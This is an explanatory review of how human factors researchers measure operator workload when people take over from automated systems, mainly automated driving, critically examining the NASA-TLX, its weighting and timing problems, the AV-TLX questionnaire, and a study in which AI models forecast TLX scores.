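# Measuring operator workload during takeover from automated systems

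## What workload means when a person takes over from a machine

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up at a given time. It becomes a safety concern when a machine does the routine work and a person stands by, as in cockpits, chemical plants, partly automated cars and, more recently, programming with AI agents that write code. That person's workload can stay low for a long time and then jump within seconds when the system hands back control or makes a mistake that needs correcting. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, try to measure this jump with questionnaires, reaction-time tasks and physiological recordings. Most of their evidence on takeovers comes from driving.

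### The stages of a takeover

For example, a driver on a motorway switches on a system that steers the car and controls its speed, then watches the road for two minutes. At 120 seconds a tone sounds because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane and the system cannot deal with it. The last moment to brake safely is at 127 seconds. The driver sees the lorry, decides against changing lanes and presses the brake at 122.5 seconds.

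For the first two minutes, this driver has a monitoring task, which means watching an automated system that is in control to notice when it needs correction. The tone is a takeover request, the signal that the person must resume control. It starts the intervention task, which is to resume control or correct the system. In driving, this task is called takeover. The time budget is the time from the request to the deadline for acting, here seven seconds. The takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first control action, here two and a half seconds.

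In those two and a half seconds, the driver has to notice the signal, look at the right part of the road, get hands and feet to the controls and choose an action. Afterwards, the driver still has to bring the car safely to a stop and find out what the traffic behind is doing. A driver can get a foot to the brake before understanding the scene, so a short takeover time doesn't prove that the takeover was easy. *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) describes a comparison of unhurried takeovers on the road and in a simulator. The road drivers, who had used automation before, regained control about 1.5 seconds sooner. Both groups rated their workload as low, with no significant difference between them.

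How the driver spends the two minutes depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, the driver must monitor throughout and may have to step in without a takeover request, because noticing the problem is part of the job. At Level 3, the driver may do other things but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 3 driver could have spent the two minutes on a side task, which is anything the person does besides monitoring or controlling the system, such as writing an email. Researchers would then have no monitoring task to measure, and the driver would start the takeover with whatever workload the email imposed.

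In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must monitor the system and take over when it fails. The more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on that operator. Skills fade without use, so someone who once ran a plant well but has since only monitored it may be clumsy at the controls, and correcting their own clumsy actions adds to their workload. Yet takeovers tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, and the operator then needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Operators get the least practice on systems that seldom fail, so Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training. Her examples came from process plants and flight decks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and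 Passi, 2026) extends the argument to people who supervise AI agents, based on evidence it describes as emerging.

### Demand, capacity and effort

Nobody has settled on a definition of mental workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed more than 500 articles and catalogued 68 definitions. Many of these set what a task demands against what the person has available, whether as a difference, a proportion or a ratio. Stapel and colleagues use the ratio:

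workload = task demands ÷ available mental resources

The ratio of task demands to the person's capacity is the share of capacity that the task takes up, as long as it is below 1. When it rises above 1, the person is overloaded, and performance gets worse however hard they try.

The ratio of demand to capacity can change through either quantity. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the traffic demands 5 from a driver with a capacity of 10, giving a workload of 0.5. If drowsiness cuts the capacity to 6 and demand stays the same, the workload rises to 0.83. According to the theory of malleable attentional resources, one of those covered in the survey by Longo and colleagues, capacity itself shrinks and grows with demand. If that is right, a quiet stretch of motorway lowers the driver's capacity just before the takeover tone raises the demand.

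Mental capacity may be divided into several pools. In the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have separate pools for seeing and hearing, for spatial and verbal material, and for different kinds of response, along with a general cognitive resource that all tasks share. According to this theory, a driver who listens to the news should have more capacity left for watching the road than one who reads it.

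Workload is easy to confuse with several related ideas, including task demand, which depends on the task and the standard the person is trying to meet. Task demand also differs from the amount of information on view. *Mental workload and driving* (Paxion, Galy and Berthelon, 2014) reviews two studies in which the more complex road had lane markings, or more visible ones. The markings gave drivers more to process, but they reported less workload and kept their lane better.

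Effort is how hard the person works at the task. A driver who finds the traffic difficult can try harder or settle for driving less well, so demand can be high while effort is modest. Arousal is the person's general level of activation, from sleepy to agitated. It affects performance, which tends to be best when arousal is moderate. Arousal can also rise without any mental work, as when a loud tone startles a driver who then has nothing difficult to do.

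Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening around them. Someone can have plenty of spare capacity but very little situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing before they had to control it, whereas the driver in the example has seven seconds.

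Underload is demand so low that attention and readiness decline. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Such a task often doesn't feel easy, because a driver who notices drowsiness setting in may have to work to stay awake. Stapel and colleagues call this state-related effort, as opposed to the effort of meeting the demands of the road.

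In *The measurement of drivers' mental workload*, de Waard (1996) reports on 15 drivers who drove on a ringroad and a motorway after taking either a sedating antihistamine or a placebo. They rated the drive as more effortful on the antihistamine, although the roads were equally demanding in both conditions. Workload therefore follows a U-shaped curve as demand increases. It is high when there is so little to do that the person struggles to stay alert, and high again when there is too much to do. A high effort rating from someone who has been monitoring a machine could reflect either too little demand or too much.

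### Ratings, performance and bodily signals

There are three types of workload measures. With ratings, people score their own experience, most often on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales. Performance measures track how well someone does the main task, such as keeping in lane, or an added one, such as the detection-response task. In that task, the person presses a button at each repeated signal, and slower or missed responses indicate less spare capacity. Bodily signals include heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity.

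Paxion and colleagues list seven criteria for judging such measures in driving, including the equipment they need and whether people will tolerate them. Of the seven, sensitivity, selectivity and intrusiveness matter most for takeovers. Sensitivity is whether the measure changes when workload changes, and selectivity is whether it changes only then. Intrusiveness is how much measuring disturbs the main task. Time resolution, or how brief a change the measure can detect, is not on the list but matters as much because a takeover is over so quickly.

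| Measure | Sensitivity | Selectivity | Intrusiveness | Time resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | High between whole drives | Uncertain | Low afterwards, higher during the task | Usually one score per session |
| Main-task performance | Good, but the direction varies | Probably low | Low | Continuous while the person is in control |
| Added task | High | Good if it leaves eyes and hands free | Moderate | A few seconds |
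| Bodily signals | Mixed | Low | Low to moderate, depending on equipment | Continuous recording, though some indices need a long stretch of it |

Ratings are more sensitive than their simplicity might suggest. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, cite a driving experiment that compared one measure from each family while people did added tasks of varying difficulty. The effect size, partial eta squared, is roughly the share of variation that the difference in difficulty accounts for once other effects are set aside. It was 0.95 for a questionnaire, 0.76 for a reaction task and 0.33 for a brain response. These figures are for differences between tasks, not changes from one moment to the next. Rating scores also need a baseline from the same setting, because in one study de Waard mentions, people rated the same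 driving task as more effortful in a simulator than in real traffic.

Performance on the main task can be misleading evidence of overload, even though it seems the most direct. When de Waard pooled studies by his own group, drivers swerved more in more demanding road surroundings (z = 1.87, where zero means no effect) and much more when impaired by alcohol, fatigue or a sedative (z = 4.51). But they swerved less when they had extra work to do, such as a memory exercise over a car phone (z = −2.63). When harder surroundings and extra work were grouped as "complexity", their effects almost cancelled out (z = −0.29). His explanation is that drivers normally let the car wander a little and steer more precisely when they make an effort. When automation is steering, the car's position in the lane provides no evidence about the driver.

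Bodily signals are attractive for monitoring because they require no extra task, but they also respond to things other than workload. Stapel and colleagues point out that heart activity mainly reflects the body's own regulation, and that movement, breathing and speech easily disturb it; pupil size depends on the light. A driver who hears an alarm, grabs the wheel and brakes hard is startled and moving just when workload needs to be measured.

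### Two tasks, one measure

Measuring workload separately during monitoring and takeover is useful only if spare capacity depends on more than the average demand of the last several minutes. Boehm and colleagues tested this with people who kept a fleet of simulated drones refuelled, and concluded that workload varies rapidly with recent events in the task. Whether an event had occurred predicted the changes only weakly, while measures of how well the person was keeping track of the fuel levels predicted them much better. Although this was only one laboratory task, the result makes it reasonable to look for changes on the scale of seconds.

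A single workload score for a whole session can misrepresent either the monitoring, which is long and mostly uneventful, or the takeover, which is short and intense. If the motorway driver's workload were 0.2 for 120 seconds of monitoring and 0.9 for the seven seconds of the time budget, the average would be 0.24. That is only 0.04 higher than during monitoring, although the takeover used nearly all of the driver's capacity. But people don't compute averages when they fill in questionnaires, and a fright at the end may well raise the whole score, so that it overstates the workload of monitoring. Researchers can't tell from the score which has happened, and Paxion and colleagues add that after a long session people may have forgotten how they felt during it. Researchers can ask more often (one driving study collected a rating every eight seconds), but Boehm and colleagues expect that to interfere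 with the main task.

Faster measures can also need more time than a takeover allows. Signals in the standard detection-response task come three to five seconds apart, so a seven-second time budget allows one or two button presses, too few to learn much about any one takeover. A common index of heart-rate variability uses the band around 0.10 hertz, where one cycle lasts ten seconds, longer than the time budget. For brain activity, Boehm and colleagues describe an early study that used 1.3-second segments and needed between five and twelve of them, or 6.5 to 16 seconds of recording, to tell high workload from low with 90% accuracy. Researchers can partly get around these limits by pooling many takeovers, but each driver soon learns to expect the next one.

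During monitoring there is enough time to use all of these instruments, but measurement has other problems. The driver does almost nothing that an observer could score. An added task may also change the state it is meant to measure, since a signal every few seconds gives a bored person something to do. Bainbridge mentions that people often suggest extra signals to keep operators attentive.

Using several workload measures at once helps, but they can disagree. Researchers call it dissociation when two measures move in different directions, as when people report an easier task while their reactions slow down. One of the measures may be faulty, but Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, take seriously the possibility that no single quantity underlies ratings, bodily signals and performance, because they converge so poorly. If so, a low rating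 after a takeover cannot substitute for a reaction time or a pupil recording, and an experimenter has to decide beforehand whether to measure how the driver felt, how much capacity was left over or how the body reacted.

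## The NASA Task Load Index: one rating for a whole session

NASA developed the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) for aviation, and researchers have since used it in cars, hospitals, power plants and software testing. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it between 2006 and 2024, including nearly 10% of the conference's papers in 2024. The index is quick to fill in and needs no equipment. But people usually fill it in only once, at the end of a session, which is a problem for studying takeovers because the session contains two very different tasks.

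### How Hart and Staveland chose the scales

*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) describes the three years of research behind the questionnaire. Hart and Staveland defined workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance, so it depends on the person as well as the task. Workload was hard to measure partly because people mean different things by the word. One person may give a high rating because of time pressure and another because of the effort they put in, and a researcher can't tell which from the number.

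Hart and Staveland began by asking people in a wide range of occupations whether each of 19 factors was the same as workload, related to it or unrelated. For at least 14 of the factors, more than 60% of respondents answered "the same". Several groups then rated those 14 after laboratory tasks and simulated flights, and Hart and Staveland cut the list to ten scales, one of them for overall workload. They analysed 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 people in 16 experiments that used the ten scales. The tasks ranged from memory tests to flying a simulator.

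People's beliefs about workload didn't match their ratings very well. When they compared the factors in pairs beforehand, they picked time pressure most often. But when Hart and Staveland used the nine specific ratings to predict the overall one, task difficulty had a coefficient of 0.55 and time pressure only 0.09. This is probably partly because few of the experiments deliberately varied time pressure. In a set of simulations where experimenters mainly varied time pressure, its coefficient was 0.23. A takeover has a deadline, so it resembles those simulations more than it resembles the average task in the data.

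Hart and Staveland wanted no more than six scales, so that people could answer during their work as well as after it. They dropped stress, which overlapped with almost everything else. They merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a decision they call arbitrary. They also split task difficulty into mental and physical demand, but couldn't test that split on the data they had.

They also dropped fatigue, because fatigue ratings rarely rose and fell with overall workload. However, most of the experiments had balanced the order of conditions so that tiredness would cancel out. The omission matters for monitoring, where drowsiness is one of the main risks. A driver who has struggled to stay awake on an empty motorway can report it only indirectly, most likely on the effort scale.

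Hart and Staveland checked the finished questionnaire by giving 13 tasks to six men. The six scales accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in a separate rating of overall workload, depending on the type of task. So the scales cover most of what these men meant by workload. Hart and Staveland couldn't check whether the overall ratings were right because, as they point out, there is no objective standard to compare them with.

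### The weights and the raw score

Each scale is a line divided into 20 intervals and scored from 0 to 100. Five run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor so that a higher number always means more workload. NASA's manual warns respondents that this order has confused people.

The full procedure has a second part. The respondent sees every possible pair of the six scales, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5. Suppose a driver has just taken over and answers as follows:

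| Scale | What the driver rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task needed | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, turning and other bodily activity it needed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | How successful the driver was, from good to poor | 40 | 2 | 80 |
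| Effort | How hard the driver had to work, mentally and physically | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the driver felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 990 |

weighted score = 990 ÷ 15 = 66

raw TLX = 310 ÷ 6 = 51.7

The raw TLX is the plain average of the six ratings. Here it is 14 points lower than the weighted score for the same answers. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which has a weight of 0 and so doesn't count toward the weighted score. Leaving it out raises the plain average to 60. The rest of the gap comes mainly from temporal demand, which has the highest rating and a third of the total weight.

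Hart and Staveland introduced weights to reduce the differences in ratings between people who define workload differently. In the 16 experiments, a weighted average of the nine specific scales varied about 20% less between people than the single overall rating did. An unweighted average fell between the two, so some of the reduction came just from averaging several answers. Nygren (1991) later attributed the whole reduction to averaging, according to *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the questionnaire's use in human-computer interaction (HCI).

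The paired comparisons also limit what a respondent can express. Anyone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, regardless of how much they think the factors differ in importance. A driver who found time pressure to be almost the whole problem can give it no more than a third of the total weight, and one who found all six factors about equally important still has to give one of them a weight of zero.

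Many researchers skip the weights. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that had compared the raw and weighted scores. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equal in the rest, so Hart told readers they could use either. Babaei and colleagues describe the raw TLX as the recommended version today, but *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), a study of different versions of the questionnaire, argues that the raw version has no significant advantage over the full procedure.

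According to NASA's manual, researchers should collect new weights for each distinctly different task, and monitoring and taking over surely qualify. Time pressure may be irrelevant to monitoring but dominant in a takeover. Separate weights can capture that difference, whereas a single set for the whole drive will misweight at least one of the tasks. Readers also need to know whether a score is raw or weighted, and often they can't tell. Of 75 CHI papers that Babaei and colleagues examined closely, 14 stated that they used the raw version and two that they used weights.

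### Thirty minutes of monitoring, ten seconds of takeover

Take an invented drive in which 30 minutes of monitoring feel like 25 on the 0–100 scale and a 10-second takeover at the end feels like 85. The average over time is:

(1,800 s × 25 + 10 s × 85) ÷ 1,810 s = 25.3

If a better takeover request lowered the workload of the same takeover from 85 to 45, the average would drop to 25.1. The scale moves in steps of five, so the improvement would not show in the rating of a driver who reported the average. The rating would show the full 40-point drop if the driver reported the worst moment instead, but it would then give no information about the half hour before.

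NASA instructs drivers to mark the point on each line that matches their experience of the task, but doesn't specify whether to report their average or peak workload. If half of a group reported the average and the other half the peak, the group's mean would be about 55, a level of workload that no driver felt at any time.

Babaei and colleagues draw on a framework by Xie and Salvendy (2000) that separates these quantities. Workload at each instant forms a curve over time. The curve's highest point is the peak workload, the area under the curve is the accumulated workload, and that area divided by the duration is the average. In the invented drive, the peak occurs during the takeover, which contributes less than 2% of the accumulated workload. Xie and Salvendy think that ratings reflect all of these quantities to some extent, but nobody knows in what proportion. Memory may bias the rating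 towards the takeover. Hart and Staveland note that each moment's experience replaces the one before and people have direct access only to the most recent, which in this drive is the emergency.

Averaging the 25 and 85 in the example makes sense only if equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in workload. Hart and Staveland doubted that they do, and Estes (2015), cited by Babaei and colleagues, found that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises. A step in the middle of the scale therefore doesn't represent the same change in workload as a step near the end.

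The ends of the scale are also hard to interpret. Two groups of people who did nothing but wait had mean scores of 12.0 and 14.8 rather than zero. Hart thought in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high, that would hold across different tasks. Hart added that pooling the results of the hundreds of existing studies might provide what was missing. A review of 556 papers found an average score of 42, which at least suggests that the invented driver's 25 for monitoring is low. But only about 3% of the studies in the review involved visual or auditory monitoring, and Hart also mentions that boredom can make an apparently undemanding vigilance task extremely taxing.

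A researcher can separate the workload of monitoring from that of the takeover by collecting a set of ratings for each. NASA's manual allows ratings during a task, after each segment or at the end. If stopping the drive would spoil the experiment, the researcher can play back a video afterwards and pause it for a rating just before the takeover request. The manual mentions a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which ratings from such replays correlated highly with ratings given at the time. The AV-TLX, a later questionnaire for automated vehicles, rates the takeover separately.

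Separate ratings still influence each other. Hart lists context effects among the questionnaire's known problems, meaning that a very different experience just before a task can change how people rate it. The same takeover may get a higher score after half an hour of quiet motorway than after half an hour of city traffic. Hart recommends giving people explicit examples as anchors. In a driving study, each participant could practise one easy and one hard takeover before the ratings count.

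### Driving versions and one-item scales

Some researchers have changed the questionnaire to suit their task. In 2008, Pauzié published the Driving Activity Load Index (DALI), a version of the NASA-TLX for driving. It is little used outside driving research. Among 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload, Babaei and colleagues found that one used DALI, one used a home-made scale, and the rest used the NASA-TLX. A driving version can include questions about things that matter in a car, but drivers still need to be told which part of the drive to rate.

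Hart approves of adapting the scales to a task if researchers test the new version, and cites a comparison of several variants for Korean drivers as a good example. Many researchers change the form without testing it. In the CHI sample, 14 of the 75 papers described altered scales, such as scales with 7, 10 or 11 points instead of 21.

People can answer a single-item scale without stopping work for long. With the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, they rate their workload several times during a task, so the researcher can plot it over time. In a half-hour drive, these ratings would show whether monitoring became harder or duller. The scale is less suited to the takeover itself, because only one rating would fit into ten seconds and giving it would compete with the driving.

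It is unclear whether a single item is good enough. Hart and Staveland found that overall workload ratings varied a lot between people doing the same thing, with a standard deviation of 48% of the mean, compared with 39% for the weighted average of the nine specific scales. However, *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (de Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) cites a comparison involving pilots' workload in which a one-item scale, the Rating Scale Mental Effort, was more sensitive than the NASA-TLX. These findings are compatible, since a question about effort is narrower than one about overall workload and people may differ less in how they understand it.

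The method of collecting ratings also affects the scores. When Hart and Staveland had people rate the same tasks by computer, aloud and on paper, computer scores averaged 2 points higher than spoken ones and 7 points higher than paper ones. The pattern across tasks was almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96, so any of the three methods works if the researcher uses it throughout. Collecting spoken ratings during the drive and written ones afterwards would add a small difference unrelated to the takeover.

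### What the score measures

Asking for a rating twice would give the takeover its own score, but researchers disagree about what that score represents. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (de Winter, 2014) approaches the problem through the history of measurement. When people weigh rocks, the numbers represent a relationship that already exists, since one rock is heavier than another whether or not anyone weighs them. Quality of life, however, is defined by the procedure used to measure it. Such a score may still be useful if it predicts something, such as the risk of suicide.

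De Winter thinks workload is much more like the quality-of-life score. On this view, the score should be judged by whether it predicts anything, such as how well the driver will handle the next takeover, and it makes no sense to ask whether 66 was the driver's true workload. The procedure also has to be exact, because two researchers who measure in slightly different ways are defining slightly different things under one name. Using the NASA-TLX loosely is therefore a serious fault. In their CHI sample, Babaei and colleagues found 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measures, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load".

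De Winter counted how often documents in Google Scholar mentioned each of 22 workload questionnaires. Mentions of the NASA-TLX had risen sharply, while many of the other questionnaires had proved short-lived. De Winter found no sign that researchers had kept improving the NASA-TLX and attributed its dominance to a Matthew effect, in which things attract more users because they are already popular.

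Counting mentions can show that the questionnaire's popularity is no evidence of its quality, but not that the questionnaire is bad. Hart concluded more favorably in a survey that it had been reliably sensitive for 20 years, but Hart is one of its inventors. Hart also concedes a problem for both critics and defenders of the questionnaire. When scores don't differ between two conditions, it is almost impossible to know whether the questionnaire missed a difference in workload or there was none.

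In their reply, de Waard and Lewis-Evans accept that workload is a useful tool rather than a physical thing, but they object to treating it as another name for a NASA-TLX score. They see workload as a share of capacity and argue that a questionnaire can capture only part of it. A tired driver may brake as promptly as a rested one by trying harder, in which case the braking does not show the extra effort. A rating might show it, but can also miss it, because people are not always conscious of such effort.

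De Waard and Lewis-Evans therefore recommend combining ratings with performance and, if possible, bodily signals. The measures needn't agree, and if they always did, one would be enough. Disagreement can be informative, as when Stapel and colleagues compared drivers' ratings with their reaction times on the motorway. But this advice is easier to follow for someone who shares de Waard and Lewis-Evans's view of workload. If drivers reported an easier task while their reactions slowed down, de Waard and Lewis-Evans would look for one explanation for both results, such as monitoring effort that the ratings missed. Someone who held strictly that each procedure defines its own quantity would see no contradiction to explain.

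De Waard and Lewis-Evans argue that rating scales have no absolute reference point, so if ratings are the only measure, researchers should compare only ratings given by the same people. An experiment in which one group of drivers takes over from Level 2 automation and another group from Level 3 would break this rule. So would many comparisons between countries, because in some cultures people find it harder to admit that they had to try hard.

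Researchers also disagree about whether to combine the six scales at all. Babaei and colleagues cite Leplat (1978) for the view that no single number can describe workload, and Galy and colleagues (2018) for treating workload as having several dimensions. Reading the scales separately can show designers which part of a takeover to change. The driver in the table above gave 80 for temporal demand and 10 for physical demand, so a designer would allow more time rather than lighten the steering. Hart found at least 40 studies that reported only the separate scales, and considers this kind of diagnosis one of the questionnaire's strengths.

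Babaei and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of several dimensions but deny that the six scales are the right ones. Hart and Staveland selected them largely because they correlated with overall workload, rather than on the basis of a theory of attention. The scales also overlap, with a correlation of 0.76 between mental demand and effort in the original validation. Hart takes such correlations as a sign that the scales all measure aspects of one underlying thing, which would justify averaging them. For now it seems reasonable to report both the overall score and the separate scales, and to treat the separate scales as tentative evidence. Using mental demand alone, as two papers in the CHI sample did, is harder to defend because that scale measures what the task required, whereas workload also depends on the person.

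Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people recruited online entered text with an unfamiliar technique, in an easy or a hard version, and filled in both the NASA-TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire. The second questionnaire is based on Wickens's multiple resource theory and has 17 scales for particular resources, such as short-term memory and manual activity. If both questionnaires measure workload, their scores should correlate strongly, and both should rise when the task gets harder. The experiment produced little evidence of either. This is a good reason for caution when comparing similar interfaces. It is weaker evidence about takeovers, because typing is a steady task and the increase in workload from monitoring to an emergency is probably much larger than the increase from easy to hard typing.

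### Forecasting the score without asking anyone

Kuo and colleagues tried to predict NASA-TLX scores before anyone does the task. They had 162 people each do one of three computer tasks: writing an email from an attachment, buying items on a mock website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a baseline version, a version with a more complex task, and a version with a needless burden, such as badly formatted text, and filled in the raw TLX after each. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then estimated the scores. Its estimates were best when the researchers told it to imagine being a human and had it carry out the task first.

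With this method, the model's estimates had a correlation of up to 0.834 with people's ratings, in the chatbot task. That sounds impressive, but each correlation covers 54 pairs of group averages in which all six scales are mixed together. A model could do fairly well just by knowing that office work is more mentally than physically demanding. The overall scores are a harder test. Converted to the 0–100 scale, they were:

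| Task | Baseline: people / model | More complex: people / model | Needless burden: people / model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | 48 / 10 | 53 / 15 | 51 / 19 |
| Website | 20 / 20 | 26 / 31 | 33 / 25 |
| Chatbot | 46 / 17 | 57 / 23 | 52 / 22 |

The model correctly scored both changed versions as harder than the baseline in all three tasks, but its scores for the email and the chatbot were far too low. Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors by relating the model's scores to people's with a straight-line fit. They fitted and checked the line on the same data, so the improvement may not carry over to a new task.

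The model also put the two harder versions in the wrong order for the email and the website. The email result means little, since people's scores for the two versions differed by less than two points. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, also reversed the order on the email task. On the website, people found the needless burden clearly worse, though 11 of the 54 participants agreed with the model's order. The model missed that item names appeared only when the pointer was over them, which was one cause of the burden.

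Kuo and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to improve early designs before testing them on people, not to replace the tests. Nobody in their experiment had to watch a machine for half an hour or react within seconds, so it is unknown whether a model could predict takeover workload. Even if it could, a forecast fitted to ordinary NASA-TLX answers would reproduce whatever mixture of peak and average workload the respondents had in mind.

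## AV-TLX: a questionnaire that rates the takeover separately

Researchers can get a separate score for the takeover by interrupting the drive to ask about it, or by asking once at the end, with separate questions about the takeover and the automated driving. Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, built a questionnaire of the second kind for Level 3 cars. They argue that the NASA-TLX and its driving version, the DALI, predate automated driving and therefore leave out things like takeover requests and side tasks behind the wheel.

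A single form is convenient because the drive doesn't have to be interrupted. It works only if drivers can remember the two experiences separately, and so far there is little evidence that they can.

### From a literature review to 19 items

Mosaferchi and colleagues began with a broad literature review, collecting factors that might affect workload in automated cars. They sorted these into nine groups, borrowing scales from the NASA-TLX and DALI and adding new ones where neither had a suitable scale. They chose to start from these two questionnaires rather than a theory of cognitive load because researchers already used them widely. The AV-TLX therefore shares a weakness that Babaei and colleagues saw in the NASA-TLX, whose scales don't come from a theory of attention either.

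Seven experts discussed the groups in three sessions and reduced them to eight. The team then wrote 23 questions, and nine experts rated them for necessity, relevance, simplicity and clarity. One statistic from this step is the content validity ratio:

content validity ratio = (raters who call the item necessary − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If eight of nine experts call an item necessary, the ratio is (8 − 4.5) ÷ 4.5 = 0.78. That is about the minimum Mosaferchi and colleagues report for the 19 final items, so the experts agreed almost unanimously on which items belong in the questionnaire. Their agreement is not evidence that drivers give higher ratings when a takeover is harder.

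| Scale | Items on the takeover | Items on automated driving | Mean score in the test (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical demand | 1 | 1 | 2.96 |
| Frustration | 1 | 1 | 3.20 |
| Personal performance | 1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Contextual stress | 1 (shared) | 3 (one shared) | 3.30 |
| Temporal demand | 1 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Visual, vocal and tactile demand | 0 | 4 | 3.29 |
| High-level perceptual demand | 0 | 2 | 3.24 |
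| Safety concerns | 2 | 1 | 3.12 |

Seven items concern the takeover and 13 concern the automated driving, with one item, about bad weather, poor light and complex roads, counted in both. Drivers rate each item on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The takeover items include "Having enough time to do take-over reduced my mental load" and "I took back control of the car as required, without feeling any mental strain". The automated driving items include "The car's transparency in making decisions reduced my mental load" and "During long journeys, using automated mode decreased my mental load".

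None of the items is about watching for the system's mistakes. That makes sense at Level 3, where drivers needn't monitor the system, but it means the automated-driving score doesn't measure monitoring. The score covers things like the displays, the driver's trust in the car's sensors and how well the side task went. A researcher studying Level 2 cars would need different questions.

### Twenty-five students and three takeovers

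Twenty-five students at the University of Salerno tried the questionnaire after 15 minutes in a driving simulator. Only two had ever used an automated car on a real road. The car drove itself for three minutes in daylight, three minutes at night and four minutes that included heavy fog. During these automated stretches, the students had a Rubik's cube puzzle to solve on a tablet. After each stretch, they took over and drove for a minute or two. The warning came 30 seconds before the first takeover, five seconds before the second and one minute before the last. The students then left the simulator and filled in the AV-TLX, followed by the NASA-TLX.

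Mosaferchi and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which they call excellent reliability. Alpha is close to 1 when people who score high on some items also tend to score high on the others, but it also rises with the number of items. With 19 items, an average correlation between items of only about 0.24 produces an alpha of 0.86.

The total scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.6. In a sample of 25, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.80. The physical demand scales of the two questionnaires correlated at 0.58 and the frustration scales at 0.59. For time pressure and performance the correlations were 0.004 and 0.001. (The p-value beside the 0.004 is 0.81, which would fit a correlation nearer 0.05, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. Neither suggests a relationship.)

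Mosaferchi and colleagues attribute the missing correlations to differences in what the questions cover. Students probably rated time pressure for the whole drive in the NASA-TLX, whereas the only AV-TLX item on time pressure is about having enough time for the takeover. Likewise, the NASA-TLX performance rating covers the whole drive, while performance in the AV-TLX means success at the side task and at the takeover.

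This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the missing correlations are encouraging, because they show that the students rated the takeover separately from the rest. But the same reasoning should apply to physical demand. The AV-TLX items for physical demand cover discomfort when taking back control and the cramped space for personal tasks, which is also narrower than the NASA-TLX scale, yet the scores agreed fairly well. Because the explanation fits only the scales that disagreed, it needs to be tested on new data. Researchers could have people rate time pressure on the NASA-TLX for the takeover alone and see whether the correlation appears.

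The students averaged 3.2 on the seven takeover items and 3.17 on all 19, so the other 12 items must have averaged about 3.15. By this measure, taking over was about as demanding as sitting in the car with a puzzle, although the questionnaire is meant to tell the two experiences apart. That may be true of this session, since two of the three takeovers came with at least half a minute's warning. However, Mosaferchi and colleagues did not compare an easy condition with a hard one, so they can't tell whether the two experiences were equally demanding or the questionnaire failed to detect a difference.

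Time pressure had the lowest mean of the eight scales, although one takeover allowed only five seconds. Perhaps the students were rating the last takeover, which gave them a minute of warning, or some average of the three. The questionnaire separates topics but not individual takeovers, so it is still unclear whether the takeover score reflects peak or average workload.

### Errors in the conversion and the scoring key

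Mosaferchi and colleagues treat the mean of 3.17 out of 7 as similar to 45 out of 100, which is close to the students' mean NASA-TLX score of 41.8. They evidently divided by seven. But the lowest possible answer is 1 rather than 0, so the conversion should be:

(3.17 − 1) ÷ (7 − 1) × 100 = 36.2

If they divided by seven, a student who reported the least possible workload on every item would still score 14. The error matters most when they compare their takeover score with those from earlier experiments. They report a score of about 45 and consider it comparable to the 49 in Yoon and Ji (2019) and the roughly 59 in Lu and colleagues (2021). The correct figure is about 37, so the agreement is much weaker.

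The scoring key has a problem too. Some items describe high workload, such as the one in which a takeover request "caused significant mental load", and others describe low workload. Before adding up the answers, a researcher has to reverse the scores for one group, so that a 7 becomes a 1, a 6 becomes a 2 and so on.

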